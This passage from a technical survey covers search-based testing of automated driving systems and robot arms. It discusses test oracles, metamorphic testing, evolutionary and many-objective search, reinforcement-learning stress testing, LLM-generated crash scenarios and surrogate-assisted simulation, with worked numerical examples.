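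Tran and colleagues point out that this definition assumes the software itself is sound and only its settings are wrong. If a car crashes because it never detected a pedestrian, changing the planner's weights may not prevent the crash, and a serious fault would then not count as a failure. The definition also depends on one particular planner, so it can't serve as a common standard for different systems.

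They instead use the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's model of a careful human driver. After noticing a danger, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge it and 0.75 seconds more to apply the brakes. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared. If the model avoids the collision in a simple simulation, the system under test should avoid it too. For example, when the model is driving at 20 km/h and an oncoming car at 10 km/h starts a U-turn ahead of it, the model collides if the cars are 15 metres apart but not if they are 16 metres apart.

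The same model applies to the pedestrian example. From 50 km/h, the careful driver needs about 33 metres to stop, counting from the moment the pedestrian sets off. If the pedestrian sets off 30 metres ahead, the driver still hits them, at about 23 km/h. A crash in this scenario would not count against the system under test, but a crash when the pedestrian sets off 40 metres ahead would. However, the modelled driver reacts only once the danger has begun, and a driver who slows down on seeing someone waiting at the kerb might avoid both crashes.

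Tran and colleagues tested Autoware, Autoware with an added emergency brake, and six end-to-end driving systems in scenarios where, according to the model, a collision was barely avoidable. Of 426 runs, 176 ended in a collision. Every scenario had at least one run without a collision, which supports the claim that the crashes were avoidable. The model considers only braking, so it will label as unavoidable some crashes that a driver could have prevented by steering.

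Other studies use quicker rules. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) counts a collision as avoidable if both the camera and the lidar detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames (about 3 seconds). This rule could wrongly class a crash as unavoidable when faulty detection software caused it.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate crash scenarios, counts a crash as avoidable if the car had either 5 metres of space to the side or enough space ahead to stop. It calculates the stopping distance in metres by squaring the speed in metres per second, dividing by 13 and adding 1.5. At 50 km/h, this is 16 metres, half of what the careful driver needs, because the formula leaves out reaction time. Even by this lenient rule, only 40% of the collisions were avoidable when the CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot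 was driving. With a learned driving system in the same setup, the figure was 84%. The number of crashes a search finds is therefore a poor measure of the number of faults, unless the tester first removes the unavoidable crashes.

### Testing without a known right answer

Often nobody can write down the correct behaviour. For example, a car could reasonably pass a parked van quickly, pass it slowly or wait behind it. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this problem by comparing two related runs. Suppose a program calculates sines and the tester doesn't know the right values. Since the sine function repeats every 2π, the program should return the same result for 1 and 1 + 2π, and it has a fault if it doesn't. A similar *metamorphic relation* for a car could be that it should slow down if rain starts and nothing else changes.

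*Differential testing* compares two versions of the same software in the same scenario. This shows what an update changed, but not whether the change is good. CoCoMagic, the search tool that Yousefizadeh and colleagues built around recorded driving, combines differential testing with metamorphic testing. It looks for scenarios where one version of a driving system violates a metamorphic relation much more than the other.

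Each test consists of a scenario and a set of changes to it, such as an extra pedestrian or different weather. CoCoMagic runs the original and changed scenarios with both versions of the driving system. For each version, it measures how far the behaviour departs from the expected relation between the two runs, counting departures within a tolerance as zero. The fitness is the absolute difference between the two versions' departures.

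Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared the original version of InterFuser, an end-to-end driving system, with one they had retrained on additional data. In one test, the search added rain and a pedestrian on the crossing ahead. The original stopped at a safe distance, so its violation was zero. The retrained version kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian, a violation of 1.14, so the fitness was also 1.14. Because neither version collided with anything, an oracle that checks only for collisions would have passed both.

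The researchers tested CoCoMagic with eleven relations, five that require the car to slow down and six that require it to keep its steering unchanged. In the tests of slowing down, they gave each search 500 simulations and repeated it ten times. CoCoMagic's tests had an average fitness of 1.55, compared with 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for an ordinary genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm did better only when they counted only tests that differed greatly from one another.

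This kind of oracle still depends on people choosing sensible relations. One of the eleven requires a car that is avoiding an obstacle to steer the same way after the search adds other road users. A car that steers differently to avoid an added road user would violate this relation even though it is driving well. If the car makes the same mistake in both versions of a scenario, the fitness is zero, so the score gives no grounds for keeping that scenario in the search.

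### Judging what a robot arm did

Robot arms pose a similar problem. An instruction such as "put the can in the basket" is clear to a person, but engineers have usually had to program a separate success check for each task. These checks tend to examine only the final state. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a robot left a bottle outside a cabinet, then pushed it in by closing the door, and the check recorded a success.

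One alternative is to have a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, judge the run. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash video frames from 1,032 simulated runs, half of them successful, and asked whether the robot had completed its task. For a tester, the worst error is to pass a failed run. The table gives approximate error rates calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

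| Task | GPT-4.1: failed runs passed | GPT-4.1: successful runs rejected | Gemini: failed runs passed | Gemini: successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5% | 75% | 57% | 27% |
| Pick up an object | 16% | 46% | 54% | 16% |
| Put an object in a container | 2% | 26% | 18% | 35% |
| Put one object on another | 3% | 25% | 42% | 13% |

GPT-4.1 passed few failed runs but raised many false alarms, while Gemini passed more than half of the failed runs in two of the tasks. Typical mistakes were accepting an object that was almost in place, or the wrong brand of soft drink. The models were worse at grading how well the robot had done the task. The best result was GPT-4.1's 48% correct on putting one object on another. Both models were nearly always very confident, even when wrong, so a tester couldn't use their confidence to choose which verdicts to check. They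 date from 2025, and newer models may do better. A verdict took about seven seconds and cost about three cents.

MANGO uses models to write the checks instead. It splits an instruction such as "store the bottle of water in the fridge" into steps: open the fridge, pick up the bottle, place it inside and close the door. For each step, it writes a short program that reads the simulator's state, such as whether the door is open. Several AI agents draft and criticise these programs. The finished programs can check any number of runs without another call to a model.

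On two sets of robot tasks, 79% and 93% of the generated oracles ran without errors. Valle and colleagues compared the working oracles with the benchmarks' hand-written checks over 2,814 runs, and the verdicts agreed in 91% of them. Some disagreements came from MANGO's mistakes, such as checking the wrong object. In other cases the hand-written check was wrong, as with the bottle and the cabinet door, or the simulator behaved unrealistically, as when an object bounced out of its container.

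MANGO also reports which step failed, which a check of the final state can't do. It named the right step in 78% of the 336 failed runs that Valle and colleagues inspected by hand, up from 50% before they corrected two faulty simulator functions. One had treated objects resting on a table as lifted because it measured their height from the floor. The accuracy of such an oracle therefore depends heavily on the simulator. On a real robot, sensors would have to supply the same information.

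### Whether people agree with the verdicts

All these oracles stand in for human judgement, and researchers have begun to check how well they match it. Birchler and colleagues had 50 people watch simulated drives, first on a screen and then in a virtual reality headset, from outside the car and from the driver's seat. They rated each drive's safety from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). The participants saw roads with and without obstacles in two simulators, and in some tests they could control the car's speed with a keyboard.

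Participants' judgement of passing and failing tests varied with the complexity of the scene and with whether they could influence the car. The lane measure accounts for neither. How realistic the tests seemed also depended on participants' age. The study used only three generated roads, and how safe people feel may not match how safe they are. Still, the red light and the speed bump show that a measure can miss dangers that are obvious to a passenger.

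*DriveJudge* (2026) proposes a way to test the measures. People label samples of driving as reasonable or unreasonable (1,083 samples in the validation set), and a good measure should score the reasonable ones higher. The share of samples a measure classifies correctly depends on where the tester sets the pass mark, so *DriveJudge* also checks how well the scores separate the two groups across all pass marks. It separately checks how reliably low scores identify unreasonable driving, which matters most when a search uses the scores to find failures.

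## Choosing and running the search algorithm

An engineer who has a search space, an oracle and a fitness function still has to decide how to pick the next scenario. The simplest way is at random.

### Random sampling comes first

Random sampling draws every number in the scenario from its range. It has no settings to tune, and because no test depends on an earlier one, it can use any number of simulators at once. Constrained random sampling also applies the engineer's rules for valid scenarios during the draw.

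How much a guided search improves on random sampling depends on how common failures are. Suppose the budget is 75 simulations, as in the searches of Ben Abdessalem and colleagues. If 5% of scenarios fail, random sampling finds almost four failures on average and has only a 2% chance of finding none. If 0.1% fail, the chance of finding none is 93%, so a guided search can help much more. Nobody knows the failure rate in advance, so every campaign should also run random sampling with the same budget as a baseline.

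More elaborate methods do not always beat random generation. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) steered its tests towards situations not yet covered and found no significant benefit over random generation.

### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm creates new tests using the results of earlier ones. The example below reuses the pedestrian and the car without brakes so that readers can check the scores by hand. The fitness is again the sideways gap between the pedestrian and the car's centre line, and a smaller gap is more dangerous. The numbers are illustrative, and real populations usually have dozens of members.

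| Scenario | Car speed (km/h) | Starting distance (m) | Pedestrian speed (m/s) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| C | 55 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| D | 25 | 55 | 2.5 | 16.8 |
| E (new) | 55 | 22 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| F (new) | 50 | 20 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The generation starts with A to D and has four steps:

1. **Selection.** The algorithm draws two scenarios at random and keeps the better one as a parent. A beats D, and in a second draw C beats B.
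2. **Crossover.** It cuts both parents after the first number and swaps the rest, which gives (55, 10, 1.4) and (50, 20, 1.0).
3. **Mutation.** It changes the starting distance in the first child from 10 to 22 metres and the pedestrian's speed in the second from 1.0 to 1.3. The results are E and F, which it then simulates.
4. **Survival.** It keeps the best four of the six scenarios, so E, F, C and A survive, and B and D drop out.

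The smallest gap has shrunk from 1.7 metres to 1.0 metre. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, the pedestrian in E misses its side by about 10 centimetres, and a small further change could cause a collision. Crossover alone could not have produced E, because no parent had a starting distance of 22 metres.

The algorithm's settings matter too. A larger population preserves more variety but uses more of the budget in each generation. A budget of 75 simulations runs out before a population of 20 completes four generations. *TESTNAV* (2026), which searches for combinations of disturbances that make a system fail, has one setting for how far children may differ from their parents and another for the size of mutations. It tried four values for each of these and for the population size. With ten random seeds, this took 5,120 runs, which few engineers with a slow simulator would have time for.

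### Two scores at once

A search often needs more than one score to judge a test run. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) tested an industrial self-parking system with a pedestrian crossing the car's path. They scored each run by the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, and by the car's speed at that moment. To add the two scores together, someone would have to decide how many extra metres per second are as bad as being one metre closer.

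NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, does not require this decision. It compares tests by *dominance*. One test dominates another if it is at least as dangerous on every score and more dangerous on at least one. Here are five made-up tests of the parking system.

| Test | Smallest distance (m) | Speed at that moment (m/s) | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 | infinite |
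| B | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.7 |
| D | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1 | infinite |
| E | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2 | – |

C dominates E because the car came closer and was going faster in C. No test dominates A, B, C or D, so these four form the first *front*, also called the Pareto front. NSGA-II sets them aside and repeats the comparison with the rest, which puts E in the second front. It then fills the next population one front at a time.

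Suppose there is only room for three of the four tests in the first front. NSGA-II keeps those with the largest *crowding distance*, which measures how far apart a test's neighbours are. The tests at the two ends, A and D, get an infinite value and always stay. B's neighbours are A and C. Their distances differ by 0.6 metres, out of a range of 1.0 for the whole front, and their speeds by 1.0 metre per second, out of a range of 2.0. Dividing each difference by its range and adding the results gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The same calculation for C gives 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, so NSGA-II drops B.

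Now suppose a test fails if the car comes within 1.1 metres of the pedestrian at more than 1.1 metres per second. B, C and E fail, while A and D pass. NSGA-II has kept both passing tests and dropped two of the three failing ones, B and E. The tester still has a record of those two, but the search will no longer try variations of them.

Sorokin and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness. With two scores, the failures fill an area, while the Pareto front is only a line, so a search that converges on the front will miss most of the area. To check this, they ran tests on a regular grid across the search space and measured how far each failing grid point was from the nearest failure an algorithm had found. They did this for the parking system and for a program that recognises handwritten digits, with three definitions of failure for each. NSGA-II covered the failures worse than random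 sampling in four of the six cases and equally well in the other two. Rewarding unusual tests and adding new random ones halved the gap on average but did not close it.

This experiment measured how well the failures were spread, and the parking system had only three parameters. Comparisons that count failures favour guided search. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), a genetic algorithm found twice as many failures of Apollo as random testing with the same budget, and the failures were more varied. In an industrial driving case, *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) reports an average of 93 distinct failing tests for a version of NSGA-II with a learned classifier, compared with 28 for random search. Guided search is therefore a good choice for finding many failures quickly, but its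 results may not show everywhere the system fails.

### Many requirements at once

Dominance becomes less useful as the number of scores grows. If two tests have unrelated scores, the chance that the first dominates the second is one in four with two scores but one in 64 with six. With many scores, almost every test lands in the first front, so the ranking barely distinguishes between them. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) recommends NSGA-II for up to three objectives.

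A car has to meet more requirements than that. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, used six: the car must keep to its lane, avoid other vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects, arrive in time and obey traffic lights. Each simulation took about five minutes, so their four-hour budget allowed about 48. A separate search for each requirement would get only about eight simulations, and any spent on a requirement the car never violates would be wasted.

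Many-objective search instead shares one search budget among all the requirements. MOSA, an algorithm originally designed for testing ordinary programs, looks for the best test for each requirement separately rather than for good compromises between them. Once a test makes the system violate a requirement, MOSA stores the test in an *archive* and concentrates on the remaining requirements. FITEST, an extension of MOSA, also shrinks the population as fewer requirements remain. *LawBreaker*'s search for violations of traffic law works in a similar way.

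### A map of different failures

A search may return dozens of versions of the same failure. *Quality-diversity search* instead looks for the most dangerous test of each kind. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a simulated car that a neural network steers along its lane.

Their tool keeps a map that resembles a chessboard. The columns could stand for the number of turns in the road, and the rows for the radius of its sharpest bend. Each square holds the most dangerous road of its kind found so far, judged by how close the car came to leaving its lane. The search goes as follows:

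1. Generate some valid roads, simulate them and put each in its square.
2. Pick an occupied square at random and slightly change its road.
3. Simulate the new road and work out which square it belongs to.
4. Store it if that square is empty or holds a less dangerous road, then return to step 2.

The algorithm picks a square at random, so a road with one gentle turn is as likely to become a parent as one full of hairpins. The rows and columns can also describe the car's behaviour, such as how much its steering varied. To find features that people would recognise, the four researchers labelled 440 roads by hand and chose the formulas that best matched their labels.

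In ten-hour runs, DeepHyperion found between 140 and 213 failures on average, depending on the features. With the best pair of features, the failures occupied 53 squares of the map. DeepJanus, an earlier tool, found about five failures in the same time. However, DeepJanus has a different goal, and the comparison did not include random sampling, so these figures don't show how much the map contributed.

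The map can also help with diagnosis, because if nearly all the roads in a square fail, the square's combination of features is a likely cause. Zohdinasab and colleagues required a failure rate above 80%, with the lower end of its confidence interval above 65%. With a 95% interval, a square in which every road failed would need at least eight roads to qualify.

### The boundary between passing and failing

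DeepJanus looks for pairs of almost identical tests, one that the system passes and one that it fails. For example, the careful driver from the previous section, travelling at 50 km/h, stops in time if the pedestrian sets off 34 metres ahead but not 31 metres ahead. Such pairs show the system's limits, so the engineer can judge whether those limits are acceptable. A single failing test, by contrast, may come from a road that no car could be expected to follow.

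*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, in which each member of the population is a pair of tests. NSGA-II optimises one score that rewards pairs close to the boundary and another that rewards pairs whose two tests resemble each other but differ from the pairs already in an archive. The tool also replaces the weakest pairs with new ones so that the search doesn't get stuck.

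Riccio and Tonella compared a well-trained lane-keeping system with a poorly trained one. Almost all the boundary roads of the well-trained system broke American guidelines for highway design, so it failed mostly on roads that engineers would not build. Many of the poorly trained system's boundary roads were realistic. Counting failures alone would not have shown this difference.

### Changing the scene during the run

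The algorithms described so far fix the scenario before the run and receive a score afterwards. If the other car brakes a second too early, they can correct the timing only in the next run. *Reinforcement learning*, the trial-and-error method that *Dynasto* uses to train the other car, can change the scene while the system under test is driving. In *adaptive stress testing*, first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, a learning program controls a vehicle's surroundings and tries to cause a collision.

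MORLOT, a tool by Ul Haq and colleagues, combines this idea with many-objective search. At each step it can make one small change, such as increasing the throttle of the car in front, turning the pedestrian or thickening the fog. For each requirement, it keeps a table that estimates the reward for each action in each situation. The reward grows as the car gets closer to a violation and jumps to a million when one occurs. MORLOT uses the table for the unviolated requirement with the highest reward in the previous step.

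After each action, it updates the estimate as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.01 × (reward + 0.9 × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 5 and the best next estimate is 10, the new estimate is 2.12. If the action causes a violation, the estimate rises to about 10,000, and MORLOT will strongly favor that action the next time the same situation occurs.

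Ul Haq and colleagues tested TransFuser, an end-to-end driving system, on three roads in CARLA. In four hours, MORLOT found violations of significantly more requirements than random search, MOSA or FITEST did. MOSA and FITEST were no better than random search, perhaps because they had to choose a sequence of up to 2,500 changes before each run began.

A replication by Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, came to a different conclusion. It found a setting in MORLOT's code that changed how the simulator detected collisions. With the default setting, random search had to rely on the calculated distance between objects, which often stayed slightly above zero in a crash, while MORLOT could also use the collision sensors. The table gives the average number of violations per four-hour run.

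| Road | MORLOT | Random search with sensors | Random search without sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

MORLOT's advantage disappeared once both methods used the sensors. Giamattei and colleagues found two reasons why MORLOT had learned so little. The code described each situation with 19 precise numbers, so MORLOT almost never encountered the same situation twice and could rarely use what it had learned. It also spent much of its time trying to make the car hit fixed objects, which earned high rewards for getting close but never caused a collision.

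They then replaced the table with a neural network, which can generalise between similar situations, and gave it the single goal of causing a collision with the car in front. Given the same four hours, the network caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn. There it learned to keep the two cars close together, which earned a steady reward but seldom led to a crash. Random search mostly sent the front car straight on into an obstacle, where it blocked the lane.

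Practitioners at a car company also had doubts about MORLOT's scenarios. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented MORLOT and 16 other methods to 21 of these practitioners, who found MORLOT's scenarios hard to interpret and wanted more constraints to keep them plausible. The practitioners were more positive about a method that trains several surrounding vehicles to act together, because the company was moving towards tests in which the traffic reacts.

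### Language models that propose scenarios

A language model can also propose the next test. *Teach-to-Crash*, from September 2026, uses two language models. A small one, GPT-5-nano, acts as the student and writes ten scenarios at a time. Each scenario has six ten-second steps, and each step assigns each of two other cars a speed and one of eight positions around the car under test. A program checks the format, CARLA runs the scenarios, and the student receives the latest ten results. If the collision rate or the time until a collision stops improving, a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, acts as the teacher and writes a line of advice for the next batch.

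*Teach-to-Crash* compares this system with PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that uses the same grid of positions, and with ChatScene, which uses a language model but no feedback from the simulator. The figures are averages over two speed settings, with ten runs of each method in each.

| Measure | *Teach-to-Crash* | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that ended in a collision | 91% | 79% | 64% |
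| Average time until the collision | 18 s | 24 s | 30 s |
| Collisions per simulated hour | 136 | 179 | not averaged |

The language models therefore find more collisions in an equal number of scenarios but, by the reported figures, fewer in an equal amount of simulated time. However, PAFOT's figures are inconsistent. In one setting, 80.5% of its scenarios ended in a collision after 25 seconds on average, and the rest should have run for the full 60 seconds. That works out at about 91 collisions per hour, less than half the reported 197. If the lower figure is right, the language models find more collisions on both measures. The paper gives no running times or token costs, so it doesn't show which method takes less time or money overall.

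The experiment also provides little evidence that the teacher helps. In the first setting, 78% of the scenarios were written with its advice, and these produced 77% of the collisions. The student's collision rate was slightly higher without advice (93% against 91%). The comparison was not controlled, however, because the teacher gave advice only when progress had stalled.

*Teach-to-Crash* also had the most distinct failures, at about 404 per run. But two failures counted as distinct if one position or 10 mph speed band differed at any step. There are more than 10<sup>20</sup> such combinations, so random sampling would almost never repeat one. The study did not test random sampling, so it is unclear how much of the high collision rate comes from the language models and how much from placing two cars right beside the car under test.

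### Which algorithm to choose

The practitioners Song and colleagues consulted wanted a common framework for comparing such methods. None exists yet, but the published results support some rough advice.

| Situation | First choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are common, or runs are very cheap | Random sampling | Finds few rare failures |
| One score, rare failures | Genetic algorithm | May return one failure many times |
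| Two or three conflicting scores | NSGA-II, with every failure stored | Covers the failures unevenly |
| Four or more separate requirements | Many-objective search with an archive | May not beat random sampling if tests are very long |
| Engineers need varied failures | Quality-diversity search | Needs well-chosen features and many runs |
| Engineers need to know the system's limits | Boundary search | Finds fewer failures |
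| Other actors must react during the run | Reinforcement learning with a neural network | Needs training time and a carefully designed reward |
| The budget allows only a few dozen runs | Constrained random sampling or scenarios chosen by engineers | Relies heavily on what the engineers already know |

When runs are expensive, a surrogate model can let any of these searches consider more candidates.

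### Signs that a search has gone wrong

*Premature convergence* happens when the population fills up with near-copies of one scenario before the search has explored the alternatives. Crossover then produces little that is new, because the scenarios it combines are nearly identical. A tester can detect this by tracking the average difference between members of the population. Remedies include making mutations larger when progress slows and adding new random scenarios, as DeepJanus does.

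Duplicate failures can make a campaign look more successful than it is. A hundred collisions may all come from a pedestrian who starts walking 29 to 31 metres ahead of the car. Testers should therefore count groups of similar failures as well as the total number of failures.

A third problem is a flat *fitness landscape*, in which many scenarios get the same score. As with pass/fail verdicts, the search then has no slope to follow. MORLOT's reward for traffic-light violations was flat because it stayed at zero until the car broke the rule. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) describes how testers of ordinary software create slopes with a measure called branch distance. If some code runs only when a number equals 100, an input of 90 is closer than an input of 20, although neither runs the code. For a traffic light, the score could be the car's distance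 from the stop line while the light is red.

The score can also improve while the number of failures stays the same or falls, as happened on the left turn in the replication of MORLOT. In that case the search is working but optimizing the wrong score, so more simulations won't help.

### Does knowledge of the system matter more?

Formica, Lawford and Menghi (2025) argue in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Domain Knowledge* that the field pays too much attention to algorithms and too little to what engineers know. They support this with two of their own tools for control software. ATHENA combines a fitness function derived from the requirement with one written by an engineer. If a car must never exceed 120 mph, for example, the engineer can reward tests that open the throttle further. HECATE starts from an engineer's existing test. The engineer marks which values may vary, and HECATE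 turns the test's pass condition into a fitness function.

On seven benchmark models, the added knowledge made ATHENA's search more effective in most cases and barely slowed it down. A version of HECATE that reads requirements from tables found a failure in 85% of its benchmarks. HECATE also found faults during the eight-month development of a cruise control system. Formica and colleagues conclude that studying one system in detail with its engineers is more valuable than averaging results over many systems. Test generation can also rely heavily on hand-written rules, as in one test generator for drones.

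The practitioners in the study by Song and colleagues similarly rated one method as highly valuable because it uses braking distances and acceleration to calculate the hardest situations a car should still be able to handle. They were less sure how well search algorithms would handle the large number of parameters in even a simple traffic scene.

But the choice of algorithm still matters. Formica and colleagues also report that guided search does better than random sampling when failures are hard to find. In the single-goal experiment by Giamattei and colleagues, the table and the neural network had the same actions and reward. The table did no better than random search, while the network doubled the number of collisions on two of the three roads. An engineer's knowledge can also misdirect a search. ATHENA's results depended on the weight given to the engineer's function, and a search that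 closely follows an engineer's expectations is less likely to find failures the engineer never imagined, such as those Ben Abdessalem and colleagues found. An engineer's knowledge is therefore safest in the rules for valid scenarios and in the starting population, where it saves simulations without directing the search toward particular failures.

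## Spending fewer simulations

A test of a driving system in a realistic simulator often takes about 30 seconds. At that speed, a three-hour campaign runs about 360 tests, and a search with a population of 20 completes only 18 generations. Many systems take longer. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) reports averages of 1.2 minutes for an emergency brake and 84 minutes for a satellite, though only 19 seconds for a parking system. Engineers can run more simulators in parallel, but that takes more hardware, so researchers also look for ways to find the same failures with fewer runs.

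### Predicting results instead of simulating them

A surrogate model predicts the fitness of a new scenario from past simulations. A search with a surrogate usually goes as follows:

1. Simulate some varied scenarios and store each one with its fitness.
2. Train the surrogate on the stored runs.
3. Run an evolutionary search for many generations, using the surrogate's predictions as the fitness.
4. From the results, pick the scenarios with the most dangerous predictions and those with the least certain ones.
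5. Simulate only these, store the results and return to step 2.

One way to measure uncertainty is to train several kinds of model on the same runs and compare their predictions. A new simulation is likely to improve the models most where those predictions differ most.

This example again uses the car without brakes, travelling at 50 km/h, with the pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second. The search has already simulated starting distances of 10, 20 and 60 metres, which gave gaps of 2.0, 1.0 and 3.0 metres. One model joins these three points with straight lines, and another fits a parabola through them. The table shows the gaps, in metres, that each model predicts for four new distances.

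| Starting distance | Straight lines | Parabola | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

The average is lowest at 30 metres and the disagreement is largest at 40, so the search simulates those two distances. At 30 metres the car hits the pedestrian almost dead centre. At 40 the gap is 1.0 metre, much closer to the parabola's prediction. The search adds both results to the training data. It never simulates 15 or 50 metres, and neither would have caused a collision.

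*Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) presents SAMOTA, an early tool of this kind for complete driving systems, which also uses many-objective search. For each requirement the car has not yet violated, SAMOTA trains three kinds of model on all stored runs. It gives more weight to models with smaller training errors and measures uncertainty as the largest difference between any two models' predictions. A global search then returns two tests per requirement, the one predicted to be most dangerous and the one whose prediction is most uncertain. With six requirements, each global search therefore leads to at most 12 simulations.

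A local search then takes the most dangerous fifth of the stored runs, groups similar ones and trains a small model on each group. For each group, it simulates the test that the model predicts will be most dangerous. This worked better than training one model on all the dangerous runs, which may lie far apart in the search space.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator, where one scenario took five to ten minutes. They gave each method two hours and repeated the experiment 20 times. MOSA and FITEST, the many-objective algorithms without surrogates, completed about five generations and were not significantly better than random search. SAMOTA completed more than 800 generations, nearly all using surrogate predictions instead of simulations, and found violations of significantly more requirements.

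For the first 40 minutes, however, SAMOTA was slower than MOSA because it had too few runs to train accurate surrogates. Starting with a database of 587 earlier runs removed this delay but made no significant difference to the final result. That many runs, at five to ten minutes each, would take two to four days on one simulator, so a database is mainly useful if the runs already exist. Drone testers have also reused a surrogate across missions.

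A surrogate also needs a short description of each test. Ul Haq and colleagues did not compare MORLOT with SAMOTA because they thought it unrealistic to build accurate surrogates for MORLOT's long sequences of actions.

Nejati and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found three ways to use a surrogate. In seven studies, the search ran entirely on the surrogate and the simulator only checked the results, as in ARIsTEO, a tool for testing control software. Three used the surrogate to discard poor candidates before simulation. The other four trained several surrogates and ran the simulator when the surrogates' predictions differed too much.

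### How a wrong surrogate misleads the search

If a surrogate predicts that a harmless scenario is dangerous, the search spends 30 seconds simulating it and gains a correct training example. The opposite mistake is worse, because the search discards a dangerous scenario without simulating it. Nothing then corrects the surrogate, and later generations move towards the failures that the surrogate already predicts well.

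In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) compared a search that simulated every scenario with one that used a surrogate. The surrogate search accepted a prediction if its whole margin of error lay on one side of the pass mark, and otherwise ran the simulator. In tests where a slower car cut in, the surrogate search considered 825 scenarios per run on average and found 88 failures, while full simulation considered 320 and found 129. Sorokin and colleagues also grouped the failures by how the cars behaved. The surrogate search found failures in 17% of the groups, and full simulation in 83%.

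In tests with a crossing pedestrian, the surrogate search found 164 failures and full simulation found 76. But the surrogate search found failures from only 11% of the groups, compared with 60% for full simulation. Comparing only the totals would favor the surrogate search, even though it missed most kinds of failure.

A surrogate's benefit can also shrink as a search continues. Nejati and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a decision tree, a model made of simple yes/no questions, identified the dangerous regions of the search space so that NSGA-II could concentrate on them. On a parking system, the search with the tree at first produced a better Pareto front than plain NSGA-II, but after five hours the two fronts covered an equally large area. The search with the tree still found about 2.7 times as many distinct failures, although a difference in one input value was enough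 for two failures to count as distinct.

### Choosing between a cheap and an expensive simulator

Sorokin and colleagues' tool, SimFusion, uses a fast simulator and a slow one. It predicts whether a test would get the same verdict in both, rather than predicting the test's fitness. The fast simulator simplifies the car's physics and supplies the true positions of objects instead of simulated sensor readings. In these experiments, it ran a test between 1.8 and 4 times as fast as the slow one.

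Before the search starts, SimFusion runs a set of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier on the results. The classifier takes the numbers that describe a scenario and returns the probability that both simulators would give the same pass or fail result. During the search, a scenario runs in the simulator that needs less computation if this probability is above 0.8, and in the other otherwise. The evolutionary algorithm then uses the scores from both simulators.

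The researchers tested two driving systems. Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, had to handle a crossing pedestrian and a car cutting in. FrenetiX, a motion planner, had to change lanes in highway traffic. They ran 592 scenarios in both simulators, and the verdicts matched in 78.5% of them for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

But both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of the scenarios, or about ten. So "agree" nearly always means "both pass", and the classifier mainly identifies tests that don't need the slower simulator. The faster simulator caught at most about a quarter of the failures that the slower one reported. The paper's text reports more missed failures than false alarms, but its precision and recall figures imply the reverse.

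Sorokin and colleagues then ran each method six times on each kind of test. The table gives the average number of failures the compute-intensive simulator confirmed per run, out of the average number of scenarios considered.

| Method | Pedestrian (3 hours) | Car cutting in (2.5 hours) | Highway (6 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 17 of 663 | 0 of 613 | 6 of 273 |
| Expensive simulator only | 76 of 360 | 129 of 320 | 16 of 70 |
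| Surrogate | 164 of 310 | 88 of 825 | 37 of 267 |
| SimFusion | 247 of 410 | 177 of 305 | 44 of 118 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the compute-intensive simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate. It also ran the compute-intensive simulator 31% fewer times (3,085 instead of 4,500), not counting runs to confirm failures after the search. The failures it found covered 88% to 100% of the groups, more than those found by any other method.

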